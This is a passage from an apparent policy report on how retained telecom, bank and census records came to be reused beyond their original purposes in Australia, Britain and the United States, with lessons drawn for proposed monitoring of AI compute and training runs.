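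Many of the bodies excluded by the 2015 law kept requesting records through section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997, a route the new law left unchanged. The 1997 Act generally forbids phone companies to disclose customers' information, but section 280 lifts the ban where another law requires or authorises the disclosure. A council with a general power to demand documents in, say, a rubbish-dumping case could therefore use that power to demand records from a phone company.

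The industry body Communications Alliance (2019) told a parliamentary review that councils had used the data to pursue traffic offences, the unlawful removal of trees, illegal dumping and unauthorised posters. Unlike the police, councils did not have to weigh the customer's privacy, keep records of their requests or report them to the minister, so these requests are missing from the annual statistics that showed a fall to 20 agencies.

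The published counts of these bodies differ, for reasons that are fairly easy to see.

- In 2018 the Alliance listed 81 entities that had sought data. Computerworld's *Data retention Centrelink councils Australia Post among organisations accessing metadata* points out that this list included police forces and counted some organisations more than once.
- About 60 of the entities on that list had gone outside the retention law, by the Alliance's estimate.
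- The Alliance had added 27 more outside bodies by July 2019, which brings the total to about 87 and explains its later phrase "more than 80".
- iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* gives "over 100", which probably comes from adding the 27 to all 81.

The best estimate is that about 87 outside bodies asked, but this doesn't show how often they asked or what they got. Communications Alliance's *Government Must Support Security Committee Recommendations and Repair the Data Retention Regime* (2020) warns that companies did not always have the data and that the lists might be incomplete. The bodies listed include a veterinary surgeons' board, fisheries departments, the sports anti-doping authority and, once again, the Taxi Services Commission.

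According to iTnews' *Telstra worried about how data retention scope-creepers store what they extract*, Telstra, the country's largest phone company, complained that some of these bodies asked for too much, sometimes didn't pay, and might be storing the data unencrypted. The Alliance added that some couldn't interpret what they received and called the company's engineers to court over minor matters.

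Parliament had also tried to keep the data out of civil lawsuits, but the bar covers only data that a company holds solely because of the 2015 law. If a company uses call records for its own purposes for six months and keeps them for another eighteen only because the law requires it, a litigant can subpoena them in the first six months but not in the next eighteen. If the company uses the records for seven years, the litigant can subpoena them for all seven. According to the Alliance, court registries usually issue such subpoenas without examining whether they are reasonable, and a person who isn't a party to the case would not normally know that a company had handed over their records.

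In October 2020 the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security finished its review with 22 unanimous recommendations, including the repeal of section 280(1)(b). It blamed the section's broad wording, according to Parliament of Australia's *Mandatory data retention improvements recommended*, but left the two-year period unchanged. The chairman, Hastie (2020), quoted the report's point that once the two years have passed, "a wide range of agencies" can use the older sections to obtain whatever the companies still hold. Two years is a minimum, and the newer law does not protect data that companies keep for longer.

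The committee's evidence from Australia also weakens the case for such a long retention period. In the official report for 2016–17, 79 percent of requests were for data no more than three months old, and 94 percent were for data no more than a year old. Phone companies put their net cost over four years at 171 million Australian dollars or more.

The government of the day never replied to the committee. Its successor replied in February 2023. In *Government commits to significant metadata reform*, the attorney-general, Dreyfus, accepted nearly all the recommendations and agreed that councils and similar bodies should stop using other laws to get metadata. Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime* reports a promise to repeal and replace the section. But the change seems to have become part of a much bigger project. The Department of Home Affairs' *Reform of Australia's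 electronic surveillance framework* describes a plan to replace several surveillance laws with a single Act, and the old interception law was still in force in August 2026. The country's independent monitor of security laws, INSLM, calls the wider reform "long over-due". The loophole, which one short clause could close, is apparently still open six years after the committee's report.

### British councils

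Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act of 2000 set out who could spy on people and why. Public debate focused on terrorism and organised crime, but the Act also allowed access to phone and internet records for public health and tax collection, and ministers could add more purposes by order. In 2002 the government proposed giving councils and many other bodies access to the records, but withdrew the plan after protests. A narrower order in 2003 allowed councils to obtain subscribers' details and itemised bills to prevent or detect crime.

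Britain's 2009 regulations implementing the EU directive left out its reference to "serious crime" and allowed access to the records wherever any law permitted or required it. A council could therefore look for a rogue trader using records that companies held because of a counter-terrorism measure.

The best-known abuse began in early 2008, when Poole council, on England's south coast, suspected that a couple had lied about their address to get their daughter into a popular school. Under the same Act, council staff secretly watched the family's home and followed their car for about three weeks. The family did live in the catchment area. In August 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful because it was unnecessary and was not for a purpose the Act allowed. The case is better evidence of how a council came to treat a power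 that Parliament had debated for catching criminals than of phone surveillance, for which people often cite it, because it involved no phone records.

Councils used that power quite often. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found in 2010 that 372 local authorities had authorised covert surveillance 8,575 times in two years, some of it over dog fouling and breaches of the smoking ban. Councils requested phone and internet records less often, making about 1,550 of the roughly 504,000 requests from all public bodies in 2008, or about 0.3 percent. Most of these council requests probably concerned dishonest traders and benefit fraud, which victims would consider worth investigating. The harm was mainly to public trust, and it led Parliament to tighten the rules for every council.

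From November 2012 a magistrate had to approve each council request for such records. Councils can now use covert surveillance like Poole's only for offences that carry at least six months in prison, or for a few others such as selling alcohol to children. After the CJEU's 2016 ruling, Britain removed public health, tax collection and financial regulation from the purposes for which officials could obtain the records. In 2019 it moved most approvals, including those for councils' requests, to an independent office. Lists of permitted purposes can therefore shrink, though in Britain it took a court ruling and embarrassing newspaper stories.

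Parliament also dealt with the problem that Australia has left open. Under section 12 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, public bodies cannot, with some exceptions, use a general power to demand information to obtain communications data from a phone company. They must use the Act, with its conditions, or get a court's approval. A 2024 amendment loosened this restriction by restoring older powers to certain regulators and supervisors.

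### Longer lists and older powers

Retained data reached new users in two ways in these countries. Sometimes a legislature, minister or court added to the list of permitted purposes, which is how the French copyright agency and British councils got access. In Australia the list stayed short, but other bodies got the data under powers that predated it. The difference matters to drafters because a ban on adding purposes without a vote would have slowed the growth of the British list but would not have stopped Australian councils from using those older powers.

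The American compute texts are much more exposed to older powers, mainly because they contain hardly any list of permitted agencies or uses to extend. The 2024 proposed cloud rule has an exception for any lawful access, which in effect does the same thing as section 280. Australian councils had to find a power in their own statutes, whereas the IRS, the Treasury's sanctions office and federal prosecutors already have broad powers that neither the proposed rule nor the remote-access rule would remove. Prosecutors do need a court order to get a run log, which Australian companies could not insist on from a council.

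The export statute's case-by-case sharing clause instead governs how Commerce shares the records it holds, including the chip register if Congress creates it. Officials can widen the use of those records under this clause without any amendment.

A growing list would matter more for the safety proposals. A law requiring run logs would probably name a narrow purpose at first, such as finding developers who train dangerous models in secret. Copyright owners would have a strong reason to seek access to the logs. The Promusicae case suggests they could get it under some other law, and the Hadopi case suggests a court might later accept an exception for them if it found the technical safeguards good enough.

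Those safeguards would be difficult to copy for compute monitoring. A watertight separation works for IP addresses because a company can store them for months without connecting them to anything else, but the purpose of compute monitoring is to connect a customer to a job. A provider could still keep identities and run logs in separate systems and join them only when a job passed a threshold. That would keep small customers' records separate, but the joined records would contain the most valuable commercial information. The European rulings are also based on protecting individuals' private lives, so a company's training runs would have a weaker claim to the same protection.

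The Australian rule on civil cases applies even more directly. Suppose Congress barred litigants from records that providers keep only for compute monitoring. The newspaper that is suing Larkfield could still subpoena the run log, because the cloud company also uses it to prepare invoices. To have any effect, the bar would have to cover the information regardless of why the provider holds it, but it would then also take away evidence that litigants can get today. Legislators might reasonably refuse to do that. They could more easily bar litigants from the log during the extra months or years when the provider keeps it only because of the monitoring rule, and require the provider to delete it when that period ends.

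Three of the measures in these histories would reduce the exposure of compute monitoring records to older powers. The British clause of 2016 bars the use of general information powers to obtain one type of record. The CJEU's ranking allows data to be reused only for purposes at least as important as the original one. The Lithuanian ruling binds the agency that receives the data as well as the company that held it, much as EU competition law does with documents gathered in an investigation. The American compute texts contain no equivalent of any of the three.

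## Financial reporting and the use of bank data for crime, tax and intelligence

Banks have reported on their customers to the US government for more than fifty years, and the proposals for compute borrow heavily from banks' duties. Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for compute providers on the checks banks make, including identifying beneficial owners and reporting risky customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the cloud rule proposed in 2024 as an extension of the same idea. The proposed rule also shared the term "special measures" with banking law. Treasury can use special measures to restrict American banks' dealings with a foreign bank that launders money, and Commerce would have used them to make a cloud company close a foreign customer's account.

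The phone companies in the European and Australian cases kept records and handed them over when asked. American banks do that too, but they also send the government millions of reports a year without being asked, and the government keeps them in a searchable database. The monthly chip reports work in much the same way, and the chip register would too, so banking is a closer precedent than telecoms.

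### What banks report, and why

In October 1970, Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which limits secrecy despite its name. Reports filed under the Act now go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Two types make up most of these reports.

- A currency transaction report covers any cash transaction above $10,000, including several smaller ones that add up to more than $10,000 in a day. The bank files it automatically, whether or not anything looks wrong.
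- A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. A bank must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects that they involve illegal activity, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that they make no apparent sense for that customer. The bank may not tell the customer about the report.

Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when that sum bought roughly what $80,000 buys today. It has not raised the figure since, so inflation has extended the reporting duty to many ordinary cash businesses. A fixed compute threshold could also come to cover more ordinary users over time, which is one reason Egan and Heim wanted theirs to change with the technology.

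Tax was one of the Act's purposes from the start. Its purpose clause in the U.S. Code originally covered reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". A companion clause on record-keeping, which the U.S. Code credits only to the 1970 Act, lists the same three purposes. GAO's *Use of Currency and Foreign Account Reports To Detect Narcotics Traffickers* (1979) also gives tax evasion and drug trafficking as Congress's main reasons for passing the law. A tax inspector who uses a cash report to find undeclared income is therefore using it as Congress intended, so this is not "function creep".

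According to an amendment note in the U.S. Code, Congress added intelligence as a purpose in the USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The new words covered "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism". Nobody had planned this use in 1970, and it applied even to reports that banks had already filed. Critics could fairly call the extension hasty but not imperceptible, because Congress openly wrote the new purpose into the clause that defines what the reports are for.

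A smaller change may fit Koops's definition better. Congress rewrote the clause again in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The current version in the U.S. Code is much longer and also mentions tracking criminal money, assessing risks and safeguarding national security. The part on intelligence now refers to "terrorism" instead of "international terrorism". Analysts can therefore rely on the clause to look into a purely domestic group, which matters to political movements in the United States. Few readers of such a long rewrite would have noticed that the word "international" was gone.

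### Who searches the reports

GAO found in 1979 that the reports had not helped as much as Congress expected, and Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the duty to file them until 1985. That year a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in filing. The duties for compute are at a similarly early stage, so their first few years may be a poor guide to how officials will use the records later.

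FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest figures, for the year to 30 September 2025. About 335,000 banks, businesses and other filers sent in these reports:

| Report | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transactions above $10,000 | 20.6 million | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Americans' foreign accounts | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
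| Cash payments above $10,000 to other businesses | 431,800 | 420,400 |
| Cash carried or sent across the border | 128,100 | 132,400 |

464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database with FinCEN's own tool, and they did so about 2.5 million times. Some federal agencies also have the data connected to their own systems, which account for another 61.4 million searches, or about 96 percent of the 63.9 million total. Many of these may be automatic checks of a name against the database, though FinCEN doesn't give a breakdown.

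It is harder to say how much the searches achieve. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases, and their chief, Guy Ficco, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right". But FinCEN's figures show that only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened that year originated from a report. In the others, investigators already had a suspect and looked for reports about them. They found at least one for 88.6 percent of suspects, but this is weak evidence that the searches helped, because any shop that takes a lot of cash will have produced dozens.

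The FBI links 47.6 percent of its active investigations of organised drug crime to bank reports, but only 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism, the reason Congress added intelligence to the purpose clause. The pattern is similar for a provision of the 2001 Act that lets investigators ask thousands of banks at once whether they hold an account for a suspect. Of 1,065 such requests in 2025, 58 concerned terrorism and 1,007 concerned money laundering. The provision covers both, so these requests are not misuse, but the proportions might surprise a legislator who voted for the Act as a counter-terrorism law.

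Reporting also removes a protection for customers. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records about them. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that normally requires a federal agency to notify a customer before obtaining those records, so that the customer can object. The notice rule doesn't apply to reports that a bank has to file by law. An agency can therefore read the cash reports about a shopkeeper in the database without his knowledge, though it would normally have to notify him before obtaining his bank statements.

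### Seizures for structuring

A reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, for example by depositing $9,900 on each of three days, is called structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986. The government must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and meant to avoid a report. It doesn't have to show that the money came from crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the person also had to know that structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed this requirement.

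The government may also seize the money, and in a civil forfeiture it can do so without charging the owner with a crime. From 2012 to 2014 the IRS's criminal investigators seized money in this way in hundreds of structuring cases. In October 2014 The New York Times reported on business owners who had lost their accounts, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) began an audit.

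TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in which the IRS had seized assets by a civil process, mainly for structuring, between 2012 and 2014. It excluded five that did not belong in the sample and 23 whose files didn't show where the money came from. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91 percent, it found no evidence that the money came from crime or was connected to any crime other than the structuring itself.

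That figure is a share of investigations, though people often quote it as the share of the money that was legally earned. It also reflects an absence of evidence, since the auditors could not prove that each owner was honest. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government had kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case. Most of the owners ran businesses that take cash, such as restaurants, petrol stations and jewellery shops.

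Teams of federal, state and local officers chose cases largely by looking for patterns in bank reports. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hits", in which the government seized the money and negotiated a settlement instead of looking for an underlying crime. In 209 of the 235 cases with usable seizure papers, the papers listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But in 68 of these cases the same customer had also made transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to do.

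Agents interviewed owners only afterwards in 92 percent of the cases with interview records, and advised them of rights such as the right to remain silent in only five of 229. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, for example that their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. In 43 of these, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Only one of the 252 owners pursued a case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed too late.

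The IRS had a reasonable legal defence. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew about the reports and admitted to deliberately staying below the threshold, which is most of what the offence requires. The agency objected that the law applies equally to legal and illegal money, so the auditors should not have distinguished between them. But the IRS's own manual described the seizure programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises. Officers also had a financial motive, because agencies that helped with a case could receive up to 80 percent of the proceeds. By September 2015 the government had shared $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases since 2012, nearly all of it with state and local agencies.

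Of all the uses of bank reports described here, these seizures come closest to function creep. Congress had made structuring an offence to protect the supply of reports about criminals, but it then became a source of cases in itself. No new agency gained access and no statute changed. TIGTA also concluded that the IRS's leaders lacked the internal data that would have shown them whom they were mostly pursuing, so even they could not see the change.

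The practice changed quickly once the cases became public. On 17 October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances, and investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 a year later. Commissioner John Koskinen apologised to Congress in February 2015 (Los Angeles Times, *IRS apologizes for seizing bank accounts of small businesses*, 2015). Refunds took longer. Fort (2018), in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service*, told Congress that the agency had sent more than 1,800 letters about 691 past cases and received 464 petitions. The IRS granted 174 of the 208 that it could decide itself, returning about $9.9 million, and recommended that the Justice Department grant 194 of the other 256. TIGTA had wanted the IRS to return the money without waiting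 for petitions, since some owners might not want to deal with the agency again.

Congress made the new policy law in July 2019 through section 1201 of the *Taxpayer First Act*. The IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it up to hide another crime. The agency has 30 days to notify the owners it can find. If an owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must return the money unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The section binds only the IRS. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also investigate financial crime, but the limits on their seizures depend on policy, which the Justice Department had tightened in 2015.

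A reporting threshold for compute would create the same temptation. Egan and Heim expect developers to split large projects into pieces that fall below it, and they want providers to watch for this and perhaps share information with one another. Suppose a law required a report on any training job above 10²⁵ operations and made it an offence to split a job to avoid one. A developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations at one provider and, six weeks later, continues training the same model with 6 × 10²⁴ at another. This pattern resembles two bank deposits just under $10,000. The developer may have been avoiding a report, or may have switched because the second provider was cheaper, and the run logs alone wouldn't show which.

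Copying the 2019 limit would protect honest developers, but it would probably weaken a compute rule more than it weakened the banking rule. Cash reports are useful mainly as clues to other crimes, whereas a report on a training job may be the only warning that a dangerous model exists, and training that model might break no other law. A better compute rule might keep the penalty for deliberately splitting training jobs but require officials to ask for an explanation before imposing it.

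### Export evasion and other new tasks

Banks also help to enforce export controls. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert Highlighting Risks* describes the first joint alert from FinCEN and BIS, issued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The alert gave banks 22 warning signs that a customer might be evading export controls and listed the goods of most concern to BIS. A second alert added nine customs codes for high-priority goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Evasion Is Target of New Tool* reports that the agencies extended their request to banks beyond Russia on 6 November 2023.

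The 2023 notice gives banks a search term to include in suspicious activity reports. For example, a newly founded electronics distributor might receive $4 million from abroad and send nearly all of it to a company that resells servers. The bank can't see the servers or where they go, but it can see that the payments are unusual. It would file a report containing the phrase "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", which lets investigators find it among the millions filed each year. BIS confirms that it uses such reports in its investigations and gives advanced semiconductors as an example of the technology involved.

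The notice therefore covers AI chips, though the agencies do not appear to have issued a joint alert specific to them. BIS published its own guidance on chips in May 2025. Thea Kendler, who had recently run export administration at BIS, called it "critical" for banks and other parties besides the exporter, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* (2025). The wire transfers in Operation Gatekeeper suggest that bank evidence could matter a great deal in chip cases.

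Using bank reports this way is planned reuse, because deliberate export evasion is a crime and the purpose clause has covered criminal investigations since 1970. Congress did not have AI chips in mind then, however, and the banks' task has grown. An alert is formally only guidance, but a bank that ignores one takes a risk, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025. Officials can therefore ask banks to look for something new without a vote in Congress or a new regulation.

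They did so again in June 2026, this time for immigration. Mondaq's *FinCEN, FDIC, OCC, And NCUA Issue Joint Advisory On Unlawful Employment* describes an advisory, issued after an executive order of 19 May, in which the agencies ask banks to look for identity theft and payroll fraud that conceal the employment of people without permission to work. The advisory lists 18 warning signs. Many lawful immigrants would fit much of one of them, which covers customers who open an account with a foreign passport, say they are self-employed in an industry such as farming or construction, and regularly receive large cheques from several companies.

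According to Mondaq's *Following The Money*, FinCEN asked filers in 2023 to include a search term in reports of suspected human smuggling, and by August 2026 it could use the term to analyse 67,540 reports covering $4.9 billion. Money transfer companies and similar businesses filed about 97 percent of the reports, but these covered only about $519 million, or roughly $8,000 each. The warning sign these businesses mentioned most often, in 57 percent of cases, was that they could find no family link between sender and recipient. That is weak evidence on its own, since people also send money to friends, landlords and employees.

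Smuggling and identity theft are crimes, so the 1970 clause covers both uses. Because the government also announced both uses publicly, they count as planned under the founding rule's test. But a clause that covers every crime can justify almost any search, as "law enforcement requests" would have done in the 2024 proposed cloud rule. Knowing that a use was planned is therefore little reassurance, and anyone worried about it has to argue that the use itself is bad.

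Governments sometimes reduce reporting duties. In 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower the threshold for records of cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In August it permanently ended the requirement for American companies to report their beneficial owners, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) explains. Egan and Heim expected compute providers to check a customer's claims about its owners against government registries, and cited the ownership reports as part of the model. Providers now have one fewer source for checking an American shell company's claims.

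### The SWIFT agreement

The United States accepted much stricter limits on financial data when it needed Europe's consent. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, runs the network that banks around the world use to send one another payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain copies of these messages from SWIFT's data centre in the United States. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. SWIFT then reorganised its storage so that, from the start of 2010, messages within Europe no longer passed through the American centre.

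The Treasury now needed an agreement with the European Union. The European Parliament rejected an interim version in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, largely over privacy. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August 2010, and its terms differ from the Bank Secrecy Act's on nearly every point that affects reuse.

| | Bank reports to FinCEN | SWIFT data under the 2010 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Criminal, tax and regulatory cases; intelligence against terrorism; national security | Terrorism and its financing |
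| What an analyst needs before a search | An official duty that the search supports | Existing information linking the person to terrorism or its financing |
| Passing on results | To other agencies, for any purpose consistent with the Act | As leads, and only for terrorism cases |
| Unused data | No deletion date in the Act | Deletion within five years |
| Check on searches | FinCEN oversees the agencies that have access | Independent overseers, including an EU appointee, who can block a search |

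A Treasury analyst tracing payments to a terrorist group may notice that one of the companies involved has hidden income from the IRS. If the evidence is in a suspicious activity report, the analyst can pass it to tax investigators, who may already have read it. If it is in the SWIFT data, the agreement forbids using it for the tax case, even as a lead, because the Treasury may share leads only to pursue terrorism. The agreement also requires the Treasury to store the data apart from other databases and prohibits data mining, so an analyst can't run a program over all the messages to find odd patterns, as the structuring teams did with bank reports.

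The limits on collection are weaker. SWIFT can't pick out one person's payments, so it sends messages in bulk, and most of them concern people who aren't suspected of anything. Europol must confirm that each American request is necessary and as narrow as possible. In 2011 the data-protection body that supervised Europol complained that the written requests were too general to check properly and that Europol's staff had relied partly on what American officials had told them orally. Europol also had an interest in approving the requests, because European police receive leads from the programme.

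EU and American officials jointly review the arrangement and publish their findings. They have generally found that the Treasury kept to the terms, and they report a small number of searches that overseers questioned or blocked. Few searches may have been blocked because analysts were careful or because overseers were lenient, and outsiders can't tell which. Even so, the reviews give the public a regular account of individual safeguards, which Commerce's case-by-case sharing of export records does not.

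In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted SWIFT's network directly. If so, American intelligence could get the same data without going through Europol or the overseers, and without the limit to terrorism. In October the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension, but the vote was not binding. The European Commission held talks with the American government instead. In November the Commission announced that it had found no proof of a breach and that the American government had assured it in writing that it had not collected data directly in violation of the agreement.

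The Commission could not test that assurance because it had no power to inspect the NSA. The overseers could not test it either, because they monitor only searches at the Treasury. The agreement on SWIFT data remained in force, and it is still unclear from public evidence whether the NSA bypassed it. A similar agreement on chip declarations could stop a tax official from searching the official database, but its overseers would not see an intelligence agency copying a cloud company's customer file.

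## Reuse of records against political opponents and minorities

In most of the tax, sanctions and smuggling cases, officials began with a suspected offence and then looked for records of it. In political targeting, officials first choose a person or group because of their politics, ancestry or religion, and then search records for something to use against them.

If export officials notice that a server dealer's reported deliveries don't match what its customers received, and then learn that the dealer is a large donor to the opposition party, continuing the investigation is ordinary enforcement. Dropping it because of the donations would be favouritism. If officials instead start with a list of the party's donors and pull every chip report that mentions one of them, they are targeting the party's supporters, even if they find the same missing servers. Because the evidence in court could be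 identical, an outsider would need to know what prompted the first search, whether the search terms included beliefs or ancestry, and whether officials treated similar people the same way.

Targeting does not always involve function creep, so a limit on the purpose of a search doesn't stop officials from choosing unfairly whom to search. If inspectors audited only the data centres whose founders had criticised the president, they would still be using export records to enforce export law. When President Nixon's aides pressed the IRS to audit his opponents, they also wanted tax officials to use tax files for tax enforcement.

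### Census tables and names, 1942–43

Americans who answered the 1940 census had a legal promise that the government would use their answers only for statistics and never to their detriment. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer have used government archives to study how that promise failed. Their paper *Discussion* (2006) traces the first attempt to undo it to late 1939, when the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening individual census answers to investigators. The census director, William Lane Austin, opposed the plan and the government dropped it. In early 1941 the government forced Austin to retire, and within days his successor, J. C. Capt, was working to change the law.

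Capt's bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he proposed an executive order to get around the secrecy rule. When that failed, he had an amendment added to a war-powers bill, which became law in late March 1942. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer 2009) quotes the clause, which let the Commerce Secretary give any record "now or hereafter" in the department's possession to any agency whose head requested it in writing for use in the war. This included answers that people had already given under the old promise of secrecy.

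In January 1942, before the law was passed, the Census Bureau's advisory committee was already discussing giving military intelligence tables that showed how many Japanese Americans lived in each small district. The tables named nobody, so releasing them arguably broke no rule. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that the army still learned from them which blocks to go to. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast and sent them to camps, without individual evidence against them.

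The Census Bureau later disclosed names as well. On 4 August 1943 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say* puts the list at 76 people. The official reason was a threat against the president, allegedly made 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia. Seltzer thinks the quick reply suggests an established routine, but he and Anderson found no similar list for any other city. They also couldn't establish whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the Washington list.

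The bureau denied for decades that it had released names. Prewitt apologised in 2000 for the tables, and in 2007 called the new evidence about names convincing. The statistician Hermann Habermann has defended the wartime staff, arguing that they served the common good as the government then understood it. Anderson and Seltzer reply that people inside the government disputed that understanding at the time. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought that nobody had made the security case for mass removal, and an experienced naval intelligence officer independently saw no need for it.

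The same clause also opened companies' answers, with much milder results. In less than three months in 1942, the War Production Board alone made 26 requests for confidential statistical information. The company files that Anderson and Seltzer traced seem to have been used mainly for war planning and purchasing, and businesses generally accepted this. The Commerce Department, which made these disclosures, now runs export controls and receives the monthly chip reports. Congress restored census secrecy in 1947, but the clause shows how quickly a wartime Congress can open records that people supplied under a promise of confidentiality.

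The tables probably did far more harm than the list of names, so deleting customers' names from compute records would not fully protect a minority. A table of rented chips by city and by the nationality of the customers' owners could lead officials to the only two Iranian-owned laboratories in a town.

### Bank searches after 6 January 2021

After supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the FBI and FinCEN asked banks to help find suspects and prevent violence at the inauguration two weeks later. Republicans on a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan investigated, and their staff report, *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (March 2024), accuses the agencies of spying on conservatives.

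George Hill, a retired FBI analyst, testified that Bank of America had given the FBI, without a subpoena, a list of everyone who used its cards in the Washington area from 5 to 7 January. He said that customers who had ever bought a gun with one of its cards were at the top. Hill's former supervisor confirmed that the list existed and that gun-shop purchases were among the criteria. Steven Jensen, then a section chief for domestic terrorism at the FBI, had the list withdrawn because the leads "lacked allegations of federal criminal conduct". Jensen believed that the bank had acted on its own initiative, but the committee obtained emails in which an FBI official sent the bank search criteria.

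Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, gave a different account of those criteria at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). She said that the FBI had asked only for customers who had been in Washington on 6 January, had bought a gun in the past six months, and planned to return for the inauguration. Very few people would meet all three conditions, while hundreds of thousands might have bought a coffee in Washington over three days. The list would show which account is right, but the bank refused to give it to the committee, even under subpoena and with names removed, saying that the laws on bank reports forbade it. The secrecy that keeps suspects from learning about reports therefore also kept Congress from checking how officials had used the bank's data. Bank of America maintains that it complied with the law,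 according to The Daily Signal's *Weaponization Panel's Findings on Financial Institutions Prompt Privacy Resolution*.

FinCEN also circulated suggestions for searching customers' payments, including looking for the words "MAGA" and "TRUMP" in messages sent with transfers on Zelle, a US bank payment service, and for the merchant codes of sellers of small arms and sporting goods. According to the committee, another document described purchases of extremist books, "including religious texts", as a possible sign of violent extremism.

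The Treasury confirmed the terms in a February 2024 letter obtained by Fox News. But Fox also quotes the Treasury's reply that the meetings with banks had begun while Trump was still president and that the terms included "antifa", "Biden", "Kamala", "Schumer" and "Pelosi". Unnamed sources told Fox that a bank had written the list, which also contained "kill", "shoot" and "Camp Auschwitz", and that FinCEN had passed it on. Because the list mixes leaders of both parties with words for killing, it looks more like a crude attempt to find threats than a search for conservatives, though it would still have caught people making harmless payments, such as paying a friend back for a campaign hat.

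FinCEN also emailed banks a slide, prepared by KeyBank, that labelled several groups "Domestic Extremist", including the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that argues for less immigration. This is harder to defend, because such a label encourages banks to pick a group first and then look for wrongdoing. It is unclear how many reports banks filed because of the slide or the search terms, or whether anybody was harmed as a result.

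The FBI based its request on a crime and a date, so by Plaskett's account it was an ordinary, if informal, investigation. By Hill's account, it was a dragnet that ranked people by a lawful purchase. Neither account fits the definition of political targeting as closely as the KeyBank slide does.

### The 2025 memorandum on political violence

By late 2025 the political positions had reversed, and left-wing groups feared searches of their bank records. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, which the White House published as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It lists assassinations, riots and attacks on immigration officers, and blames organised campaigns that it groups under "anti-fascism". It says that attitudes including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism,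 anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" run through the violence.

Several of the memorandum's orders concern financial records. Terrorism investigators are to look into people and institutions that fund those who commit political violence. The Treasury is to trace the money and tell banks what to report as suspicious. The IRS commissioner is to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence, even indirectly, and to refer offending organisations and their staff to the Justice Department. Agencies must follow existing law in carrying out these orders, and the memorandum gives them no new right to records. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) presents the strategy as aimed at violence and intimidation. The Justice Department has denied that carrying out the strategy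 infringes freedom of speech.

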